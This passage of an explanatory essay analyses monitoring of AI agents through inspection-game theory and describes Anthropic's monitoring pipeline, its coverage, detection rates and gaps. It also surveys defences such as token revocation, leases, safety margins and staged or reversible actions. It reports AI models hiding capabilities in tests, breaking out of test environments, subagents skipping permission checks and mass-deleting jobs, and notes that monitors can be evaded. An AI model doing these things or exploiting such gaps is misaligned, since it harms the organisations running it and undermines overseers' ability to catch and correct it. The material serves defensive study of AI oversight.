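An inspection game usually assumes that the inspector learns something only by inspecting, while the inspectee can watch the inspector. In FlipIt, the game that van Dijk and colleagues introduced, neither player can see what the other is doing. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any time by making a move, for example by stealing the password or resetting it. A player discovers who was in control only by moving, and every move has a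 cost. Player $i$'s benefit is

$$\beta_i = \gamma_i - k_i \alpha_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of time that the player controls the resource, $\alpha_i$ is how often the player moves, and $k_i$ is the cost of a move.

Suppose the defender resets a password every week and the attacker steals it every four weeks, with neither knowing the other's schedule. Each theft gives the attacker access for an average of half a week before the next reset, so the attacker has control for half a week out of every four, or an eighth of the time.

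Van Dijk and colleagues proved that moving at fixed intervals from a random starting point beats any other independent spacing at the same average rate, provided the opponent receives no information during the game. The result reverses if the attacker learns the time of the defender's last move. A password thief can learn that time by trying to log in. If passwords are reset on a fixed schedule, the thief soon works it out and can steal each new password just after the reset.

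If the defender waits a random time between resets, with the same distribution as in the random checks above, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best response is then to move at regular intervals or give up. The table shows the share of time the defender is in control when both players move once a week on average.

| Defender's resets | Attacker doesn't know the schedule | Attacker learns the time of the last reset |
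|---|---|---|
| Every seven days | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Random, once a week on average | 37% | 37% |

As with the two-day fault, the defender gives up some performance against an uninformed opponent to protect against an informed one. The loss is larger here, at 13 percentage points compared with four.

A fixed schedule can still work against an informed attacker if it is frequent enough. If stealing the password takes as much effort as ten days of control is worth, a weekly reset makes every theft a loss, and a rational attacker gives up. For this reason, van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make their own moves easy, for example by using virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an administrator can quickly replace with a clean copy.

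They also tested a mixture, in which the defender waits for a fixed period after each move and then for a random period. In simulations against an informed attacker, this raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140% compared with fully random timing, because the defender spent less on moves. Nobody had proved which schedule was best.

Later work varies the players. *QFlip* (2019) studies a player that uses reinforcement learning to decide when to move, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders. Insiders matter because a secret schedule offers no protection once one of them leaks it.

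### How well these games fit AI agents

The comparison with ticket inspection is weakest on deterrence. Passengers buy tickets to avoid a fine, but an AI agent pays no fine. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, which might influence a model that anticipates this and has something to protect. Even then, the model may hide its capabilities instead of behaving better, as GPT-5 sometimes did in Apollo Research's tests.

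If the penalty $b$ is zero, Avenhaus's condition can't be met, because a violator who is certain to be caught is still no worse off than if they had complied. Sport also depends heavily on deterrence, and *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* cites an estimate that sanctions deter athletes only if they believe the chance of punishment is at least 30%. A belief like that doesn't restrain an agent that deletes files because of a bug. A company should therefore choose its coverage based on how many harmful sessions it can tolerate before somebody notices, because a rate borrowed from a model of fines could be far too low.

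Inspection games also assume a player with stable aims who calculates what it will gain, but many failures in AI agents don't involve such a player. If a software update makes an agent forgetful, the fault doesn't depend on when the checks happen, so checks at fixed intervals will find it sooner on average than random ones, unless the fault happens to follow the same cycle. Random checks are safer for a model that might behave strategically. A company that can't tell which problem it has can run regular checks and add some at random times.

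The assumption that an agent can count reviewers' visits also holds only for some agents. An agent that starts each session without memory can't learn when reviewers last looked, but one that keeps notes or can read the folder where reviewers store their reports might. Training can also expose a model to many examples of how people monitor it, even if it remembers no particular inspection.

A company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) considers one inspector and many inspectees who influence each other, which is closer to this situation than a two-player game. But copies of a model can behave alike without influencing each other, because they share the same weights. A weakness in one copy is therefore probably present in the others, whether or not reviewers have found it.

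FlipIt requires particular care because a defender's move both reveals who had control and takes control back. Replacing an agent's whole environment with a clean copy can do something similar, at least if the fault was in its files or memory, but it won't remove a problem in the model's weights. Reading the agent's log only provides information, which somebody still has to act on.

The game also treats the resource as a single thing that one player controls completely, but an agent can be careful with a company's code and careless with its customer data. The game measures harm by how long the attacker has control, and Van Dijk and colleagues intended it for attackers who want lasting control, not those with a single mission. An agent that sends a secret to the wrong address needs control for only a moment, so the full loss can occur even if the defender holds the resource 99% of the time.

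## How AI companies monitor agents in use

An AI company whose staff run agents all day produces far more logs than people can read, so models read most of them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another model's actions and the reasoning text the other model uses to plan them. Only a few cases reach a person. Anthropic has published detailed figures for a system like this that monitors its own staff's use of Claude.

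### One session in Anthropic's system

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic asks a coding agent to clear failed jobs from a shared computing cluster. The agent lists the jobs, decides which to remove, and issues a delete command that mistakenly removes her colleagues' jobs too. The command runs immediately, and the main monitoring system reviews it afterwards from the log.

In its April 2026 alignment risk update, which concerns the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes what happens next:

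1. A first monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. For the most common agent software, it reads all such output from most internal users.
2. A second monitor reads the output together with the prompt that led to it. It examines everything the first monitor flagged, plus a quarter of the exchanges in which the agent took an action. An exchange is one prompt and the model's reply.
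3. A further filter removes common kinds of false alarm. It discards 95% of the second monitor's flags.
4. Software summarises the most worrying sessions that remain, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week.
5. If the researchers find something strange, they report it on the company's internal chat, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating. They may reverse the action, search for similar ones, close a security gap or change how the company trains its models.

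In April, both monitors used Claude Opus 4.6. The first has much less to read, because an agent's prompt includes the history of the session. In a session of 100 exchanges that each add the same amount of text, a monitor that read every full prompt would read about 50 times as much as one that read only the new part. Because later prompts also contain the agent's earlier actions, the second monitor covers most of what these agents do by sampling a quarter of the exchanges.

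The engineer's mistake resembles two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitors flagged both, but neither reached the researchers through this system. Anthropic thinks the later filter probably removed them because it focuses on signs of catastrophic risk, and says it would have liked the system to report them.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

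A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect, so the agent has to wait. It can prevent irreversible harm, but it has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far in the session, and every false alarm interrupts someone's work. The check is also valid only if the action that runs is the one that was checked, which the system call wrappers Watson studied could not guarantee.

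A monitor that reviews actions after they happen can spend longer on them and use the whole session, but by then staff can only repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Anthropic therefore describes its later review as a defence "against the threats that we can recover from". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

One argument for later review is that a model that does serious harm once will probably try again, which gives monitors another chance to catch it. Anthropic supports this with a calculation that assumes a model has many opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with the same small probability. Whatever that probability is, there is at least about a 63% chance that the model attacks either never or more than once.

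That figure includes a 37% chance that the model never attacks, so it is less reassuring than it looks. When the model does attack, it attacks only once about 58% of the time, and a model that attacked even more rarely would be more likely to attack only once. The argument works better for a model that misbehaves persistently than for one that very occasionally does something terrible.

Anthropic also has measures that can stop an action. A second employee must approve access to model weights, and people review code before it enters shared codebases. For its most autonomous internal agents, the company uses either a sandbox or a classifier (a model trained or instructed to sort actions) that can block an action. As of April, Anthropic had not tested the sandbox or the classifier against the threats in its update, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two.

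Anthropic added a stronger blocking monitor after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic has asked them to run continuous monitoring that can end an exercise in the same way.

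If a model in training loses reward only when a blocking monitor catches it, it could learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid creating that incentive. Some high-risk environments had not yet received an updated version at the end of August.

### Coverage

The share of activity that Anthropic's monitors examine depends heavily on where it comes from. The table gives the rates from April.

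| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges with actions, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
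| An additional sample of all traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, gives the same rates. By then the second monitor used a newer model, Opus 4.8, and about half of the text from common agent software reached it at some point.

An agent running outside the common software gets far less scrutiny. The second monitor reads only one exchange in 500, although a long session gives it more than one chance to sample the agent's work. Anthropic acknowledged in April that the gaps in its coverage were partly predictable and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these weaknesses without being told the details, which it left out of the public version.

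In one incident in the August report, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this. The company has since introduced blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the checks.

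Evaluations were a larger gap, because the system did not cover most of them in April. It also did not cover reinforcement learning, which had separate monitors. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company later said its containment and monitoring work had missed this gap, especially in evaluations run by other organisations. By 31 August, it had extended these after-the-fact reviews to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

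Outside evaluators estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex agents (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). These percentages are upper limits on coverage, since eligible traffic can still go unexamined.

### Sensitivity

Anthropic tested its second monitor on transcripts known to contain bad behaviour. The table shows results for the version in use in April, which reasons before giving a verdict.

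| Test material | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| 20 hard benchmark cases | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor did best on invented material and worse on the seven real cases, though seven is too few to establish a difference. It also did worse when the harmful part made up less of its input. Anthropic points out that the test with harmless text on both sides is less like real use, because the monitor runs many times during a session and gets several chances. On the company's own set of test transcripts, the rate was still 87% with 400,000 harmless tokens added at the start.

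These rates apply when the agent isn't using a method designed to defeat the monitors. Anthropic says a model that knew certain strategies could bring the rate close to zero.

A flag from the monitor also doesn't guarantee that a person will notice. To test the later filter, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four of them got through. With so few cases, the true rate at which the filter passes such transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The company regularly changes the filter without measuring the effect on what gets through, so this result describes an earlier version. Anthropic had not run a comparable test of the filter that follows the first monitor.

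Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to put flaws in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, a set of tests before release, missed the behaviour because the tests never recreated those conditions. The monitoring system detected it when it occurred, and also found several cases of dishonesty in real use that nobody had noticed by other means.

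All these monitors read text, so they work best when an agent's reasoning and actions show what it is doing. Based on its pre-release tests of models, AISI reported on 2 December that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Companies can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's researchers are making progress with tools that translate this activity into text. Some of the company's production monitors are based on such tools. The tools could in principle expose a plan that an agent never writes down, but a mistranslation could also hide a real plan or suggest one that doesn't exist. The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

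### Detection delay

An automated monitor can find a problem quickly even if it doesn't block anything. In one incident at OpenAI, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until somebody killed it (OpenAI's report, cited in Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*).

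Most of the delay therefore came after a person had started looking, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in two and a half hours. A faster monitor would have helped much less than a quicker decision or a rule that suspends an agent while somebody reviews the flag. One incident can't show how long OpenAI usually takes to respond.

Anthropic's April description of its monitoring system doesn't give the typical time between an agent's action and its discovery. Researchers read a batch of sessions each week, which suggests a delay of days for cases that go through the normal process. The company hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misconduct but not necessarily subtler kinds.

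Detection can take much longer outside the normal process. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and on 30 July reported three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. It had gone undetected for six to eight months, although the evidence was in the logs throughout.

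A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. The blogger's account of the August report describes a setting that, for Anthropic's outside data workers, disabled the classifiers meant to block dangerous biological content. It lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off the log of flags, so reviewers received nothing that might have made them suspicious. For those eleven months, Anthropic relied on a control that it had not recently checked was running. The classifiers monitored how people used the models, not what agents did, and a later review of the transcripts Anthropic had kept found no evidence of concerning misuse.

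### What full coverage would cost

Suppose a company's agents produce a million exchanges a week, ten of them harmful, and the company uses a monitor and filter with the rates that Anthropic measured. If the monitor examines every exchange, it flags about 10,000. The filter discards 95% of these and leaves about 500, of which roughly seven are harmful. Reviewers who have time for only 50 will see those seven only if the software ranks them near the top. Reading all 500 at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours a week, or about three full-time reviewers.

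Greater sensitivity can make this worse. When Anthropic let its second monitor reason before answering, it flagged 100% of invented dangerous transcripts, up from 92%. It also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, which more than tripled the later stages' work.

Reviewers can also dismiss alarms too readily. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. By the spring of 2026, its staff were finding problems in these environments faster than they could filter or fix them, though the company doesn't attribute the dismissals to fatigue. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

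To save compute, a company can use a simple search to choose which transcripts a model reads. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that contained them. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The method suited this search because an agent that reaches the internet usually leaves an address in the log. A simple first scan would be more likely to miss a careless deletion or a misleading report, which has no such marker.

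Privacy limits how far back a company can look. According to the same blogger, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks look harmless one request at a time. The company reports that it caught several attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data would lose some of that privacy, and the blogger expects heavily regulated businesses to object.

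### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the UK AISI incident. The change was a precaution, since Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

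They gave these less credit for two main reasons. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version and that outside readers therefore can't judge.

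METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but not on how well the evidence supported it. This affects how long the rating will last, because good monitoring can keep working for a while as models improve, but a rating that rests on limited capability becomes outdated as soon as models become more capable. METR's time-horizon trend suggests that this will happen soon.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

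Another METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March testing Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission.

On 15 October, five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff closer access for future work. They receive company computers, office space, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic will have no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before this announcement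 and did not have that access.

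## Ways to protect the interval between checks

Monitors like Anthropic's look for harm in what an agent does between checks. Another approach is to keep a check's result valid for longer, or at least to detect when it no longer holds. A system can record every change, let a check's result expire, stay well away from unsafe states, refuse to act on an outdated version, or keep its actions reversible. Engineers first used these methods with small devices, file servers, robots and databases, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to AI agents.

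### Recording every change

Remote attestation, in which a trusted computer checks the memory of a distant device, normally shows only what the device held at the moment of the check. The trusted computer sends a random number, and a protected program on the device computes a short code from that number, a secret key and the contents of memory. The random number stops the device from reusing an old code.

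Checking often enough to catch malware that comes and goes takes up much of the device's time. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* also points out that it is hard to determine how fast the fastest malware is.

The paper's alternative, called RATA, doesn't depend on that speed. An added circuit detects every write to the memory that holds the device's programs and stores the time of the latest one. No software can alter this record, and any attempt to do so resets the device. The code that the device sends back covers the record as well as the programs. The trusted computer chooses a starting time $t_0$ and accepts the device only if

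$$t_{\text{last change}} < t_0 \quad \text{and} \quad H = H_{\text{expected}}$$

where $H$ is the code it received. Suppose it asks at noon whether the software has stayed the same since ten o'clock. Malware that arrived at 11:00 and deleted itself at 11:05 leaves the right programs in memory, so the second condition holds. But deleting a program is also a write, so the record shows 11:05 and the first condition fails.

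Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so one version of RATA stores the random number from the first genuine request after a change. If a later response contains the same number that the trusted computer received last time, nothing has changed since then. This version shows that a change occurred but not exactly when. The device must also verify who sent each request, because malware could otherwise submit an old number and make the record look untouched.

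RATA's circuit adds less than 5% to the processor's hardware and doesn't slow its programs. It can also make checks faster, because if nothing has changed, the device needs to measure only the 32-byte record, which takes about a tenth of the time needed for four kilobytes of programs. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls all the software, as long as they can't tamper with the circuit. RATA doesn't prevent changes, since that would also block legitimate updates.

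Software can behave differently even when its code hasn't changed. RATA's record covers program memory but not the data that programs work on, and some attacks misuse existing code by corrupting its data. Monitoring only an AI model's weights has a similar limitation. A perfect record showing that the weights hadn't changed would not have revealed the notes that made SE-Agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, the line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt, or the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5. Even with the same weights and prompt, a model's output can vary from run to run.

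The company with the coding agent could also record changes to the agent's instructions, tools and memory. But the memory and prompt change constantly during normal work, so a complete record would nearly always show a change. The method suits parts that should stay fixed between releases, but somebody still has to decide which changes to the other parts matter.

### Leases

A file server has a similar problem when workstations keep their own copies of its files. Checking before every use that a copy is current is slow. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes that the server guarantee that a file won't change for a fixed term unless the workstation approves the change.

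In their example, a workstation obtains a ten-second lease on a typesetting program. Five seconds later it can run its copy again without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check with the server first. If somebody installs a new version in the meantime, the server delays the change until every leaseholder has approved it or the remaining leases have expired. To open the file again by name, the workstation also needs a lease on the binding between the name and the file, and on the permissions, because these can change too.

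If a workstation uses files at an average rate $R$, can rely on each lease for a time $t_c$, and shares no files with others, the server handles only a fraction of the original checks:

$$\frac{\text{checks with leases}}{\text{checks without leases}} = \frac{1}{1 + R\,t_c}$$

At the 0.864 uses per second that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease leaves about 10% of the checks and a thirty-second lease about 4%. Longer leases remove few additional checks, and they make everyone wait longer if a leaseholder crashes. The workstation also has to subtract message delays and an allowance for clock error from the lease term. Otherwise it might keep using its copy after the server has allowed a change.

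### Permissions that expire

A lease on a file prevents the change that would make a check stale. An expiring permission is weaker, because it only limits how long the permission can last after the reason for it is gone. Programs usually prove to an online service that they have permission by presenting an access token, which works until it expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, tokens from Entra, the company's identity service, last one hour by default. When a program asks for a new token, Entra checks the account and the rules again.

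If an administrator disables an account before its token expires, the token continues to work. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a post on the security blog Insinuator, puts this gap at up to 90 minutes. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use, without removing the risk.

The company therefore added revocation signals. When an administrator disables an account or somebody changes a password, Entra notifies the services that accept its tokens, and they can reject a token before it expires. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), the standard for these signals, covers "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation (2025) gave it final approval in September 2025. The table gives the delays in Microsoft's documentation.

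| Change | Time until it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Account disabled, no revocation signals | When the token expires, after one hour by default |
| Account disabled, with revocation signals | Usually almost at once, but up to 15 minutes |
| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | At once, where the service supports it |
| New access policy or group membership | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy changes |
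| Guest account disabled | No immediate enforcement |

Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours when revocation signals are in use. This spares users interruptions, but a missed signal could leave a token usable for much longer than an hour.

AI agents may use accounts made for software, and these have less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, signals for such accounts work only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its cloud data. The signals don't work for managed identities, which are software accounts whose credentials Microsoft handles.

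### Revocation that stops too early

A service can receive a revocation signal and still not act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing on its tool calls. Two receivers accepted revocations and forwarded each one to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways.

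Both receivers confirmed that they had stored the revocation, so the sender could reasonably think it had worked. In each of 30 repeats, however, the four cut-off gateways carried out all 112 of their assigned calls, out of 225 in total. Under normal delivery, none of the 225 took effect. The researchers had fixed the share of calls behind the broken link in advance, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

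Liu and colleagues also ran an agent that chose its own next steps after the revocation. With the fault, the gateways allowed 344 further calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 calls. They propose treating a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check finds no forbidden effects during a set period. Even then, the conclusion covers only the gateways and calls included in these checks.

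*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may also have passed on its authority by using its token to create another token or start a job that no longer checks the original. Cancelling the original token then leaves the new token or job active.

### Limits on actions instead of time

Expiry times were designed around people, who make perhaps one request a second. An agent can make a hundred or more. If an agent makes $v$ calls a second and its token lasts a time $\mathrm{TTL}$, the number of calls it can make after losing its permission is at most

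$$V = v \cdot \mathrm{TTL}$$

In the 60 seconds before a token expires, a person making one call a second can make 60 calls, and an agent making 100 calls a second can make 6,000. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes requiring fresh permission after a fixed number of calls, however quickly the agent makes them. The table shows simulated results for an agent making 100 calls per time step, with each step treated as one second.

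| Rule | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Token expires after 60 seconds | 6,000 |
| Software checks the permission on use, with delays | 2,400 |
| Issuer cancels the token at once, with a 5-second network delay | 500 |
| Agent needs fresh permission after every 50 calls | 50 |

These figures follow almost directly from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic more than it tests a real system. Renewing permission every 50 calls takes time, and a lower limit takes more. If an agent delegates work to other agents that have their own allowances, the total number of calls can exceed 50.

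The length of an agent's lease can also depend on how much harm the permission could do. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that needs extra authority may hold read permission for up to 60 minutes but write permission for only 20. The agent can return either permission early. Otherwise, the issuer withdraws it when the time runs out, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

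An expired lease doesn't prove that its holder has stopped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a worker program that pauses because the machine is short of memory. Its lease runs out, and the scheduler gives the job to another worker. The first worker then resumes where it left off, with no signal that it has lost the job. The target of its next change has to reject that change by checking a number that rises each time the job is reassigned, much like the epoch in Shajari's trading system.

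### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers often can't monitor robots and vehicles continuously either. A digital controller measures the machine's state, issues a command, and holds that command until the next measurement. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) explains that satisfying the usual safety condition at each measurement doesn't ensure that the machine stays safe in between.

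The remedy is a margin. If a machine moves towards a limit at no more than $v_{\max}$ and the controller checks it every $T$ seconds, its distance $d$ from the limit at each check must satisfy

$$d \ge v_{\max}\,T$$

A vehicle that is 10 metres from the edge of a platform and can move at most 2 metres a second needs another check within 5 seconds, if it can stop instantly. If it takes a second to respond and keeps moving at full speed until then, it needs the check within 4 seconds. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a general version, in which the margin has to be at least the fastest rate at which a measure of safety can change, multiplied by the time between checks.

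A margin reduces usable space. With a check every 5 seconds, the vehicle has to stay 10 metres from the edge, but with a check every half second, 1 metre is enough. A larger margin can also force the controller to correct the vehicle's course more strongly. Some designs accept small violations instead. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows how measuring often enough can keep a system within a slightly enlarged safe region.

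Nobody knows a comparable speed limit for an AI agent's behaviour. The motor and the laws of physics limit the vehicle's speed, and everyone can agree on how to measure its distance from the edge. But people have not agreed on how to measure how far an agent running tests is from deleting a database, and in one sense the distance is a single tool call.

An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent began giving refunds after one misleading conversation, and a vendor can replace a model overnight. METR's time horizon gives an average past growth rate for what the best models can do, but future growth could be faster.

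An outside control can impose a limit where none exists naturally. Parakhin's rule guarantees that an agent makes no more than 50 calls before somebody checks its permission again. This works well if each call can do only a little damage, such as spending one dollar. It protects much less if any one of the 50 calls could delete the company's data, so the agent also needs a limit on what it may do at all.

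### Committing only if nothing has changed

Optimistic concurrency control, a method used in databases, allows changes during the window but prevents outdated actions from taking effect. Each record has a version number. A program that has read version 17 sends its update on the condition that the version is still 17. The database compares the numbers and makes the update in one atomic step. The method is called optimistic because the program proceeds without locking the record, and conflicts are detected only at the end. Web servers offer something similar through the `If-Match` request header.

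This leaves no gap between the last check and the action, unlike the validation before execution that Jiang and colleagues use for web pages. But not every change to a record makes an action unsafe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules on 16 kinds of operation that an agent might carry out in a company's computer systems. In one of these operations, the agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to make that snapshot the official copy.

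| Change while the agent decides | Block after any change in the system | Block if the record's version changed | Block if a required condition no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Somebody updates an audit field in its record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Another program logs an unrelated note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

When the researchers changed the data while the agent was deciding, all three rules prevented every unsafe update they were meant to cover. Without a rule, 45.5% of updates were unsafe. But when a change left the action safe, the strictest rule still blocked every action, the version rule blocked 80% and the condition rule blocked none. The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test, so the version rule could block a larger or smaller share in a real system.

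The condition rule catches only the hazards on its list. Zheng and colleagues tried five that weren't listed, such as an approval that had since expired, and the rule missed all five. The version rule caught three of them because they happened to alter the same record. A company therefore has to choose between the precise condition rule and the cruder version rule, which catches some dangers nobody foresaw.

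Both rules missed hazards recorded elsewhere. In one case, an agent deleted a file just after somebody had added a reference to it in another table. Making the delete command search for references first didn't help when the program adding the reference was still saving it. The search worked only when both programs had to lock the file's record before acting, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

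Two agents can create the same kind of problem even if no record changes unexpectedly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, but two agents sharing the job can buy two if each checks only its own limit. To prevent this, the first agent has to reserve the right to buy before it acts, so that the other cannot buy as well.

### Who keeps the version number

The agent's software should store the version number, because a model may get it wrong. When Zheng and colleagues let models copy the number into their own requests, a small model, Phi-4-mini, got it wrong 43.7% of the time. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version after a change, so the database accepted an unsafe update. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three models and 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's. No unsafe updates were accepted this way when the software supplied the number.

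The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Small open models did so 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given data that might be out of date. The rate was 26.6% with current data, 5.2% when the message said that a required condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition. The database would have stopped these attempts anyway, but each one wastes time and tests the rule again.

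The check takes well under a millisecond, but a failed check can discard several seconds of the agent's reasoning. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking the data first when wasting a model call is worse than keeping other agents out. It also found that checking only when an agent writes can miss outdated data. One agent read an early version of a support ticket and passed the job on without writing anything, so no check ran, and the next step relied on the old ticket.

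Optimistic methods can also speed up agents. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes software that predicts an agent's next steps, starts tool calls early in a separate copy of the files, and keeps the results only if they are consistent with what actually happened. On three sets of coding and command-line tasks, this made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, and an audit of 4,010 records found no wrongly kept results. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, if the records were independent.

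These methods require the target to check the version or condition when it acts. A company can set this up for its own database, but an outside service may not support it. In that case, tool fusing, which combines a check and an action in one tool, shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

### Staging changes before they take effect

If a check may be out of date, the software can delay the action's effect until somebody checks again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that does this. When an agent edits or deletes a file, the system stores the change separately and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the files as if its changes had gone through. The user can then accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't accept its own changes.

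Staging an agent's changes until the user accepts them protects only what goes through the file system. A command that sends an email or changes a remote database still takes effect immediately. The delay also creates a new gap, because colleagues may edit the original files before the user accepts the agent's version. A long queue of staged changes therefore needs its own version check.

*Atomix* (2026) extends staging to tool calls. It groups the data an agent has read and the agent's planned effects into a transaction. Where possible, it holds these effects until no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive, then releases them together. If it can't hold an effect back, it can run a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *MemTX* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's memory. For example, an agent can't issue a refund while its belief that the customer qualifies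 is still provisional.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Other systems let the action go ahead and prepare to reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two of them. SagaLLM works out compensating actions for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

Rollback is still rare in agent systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

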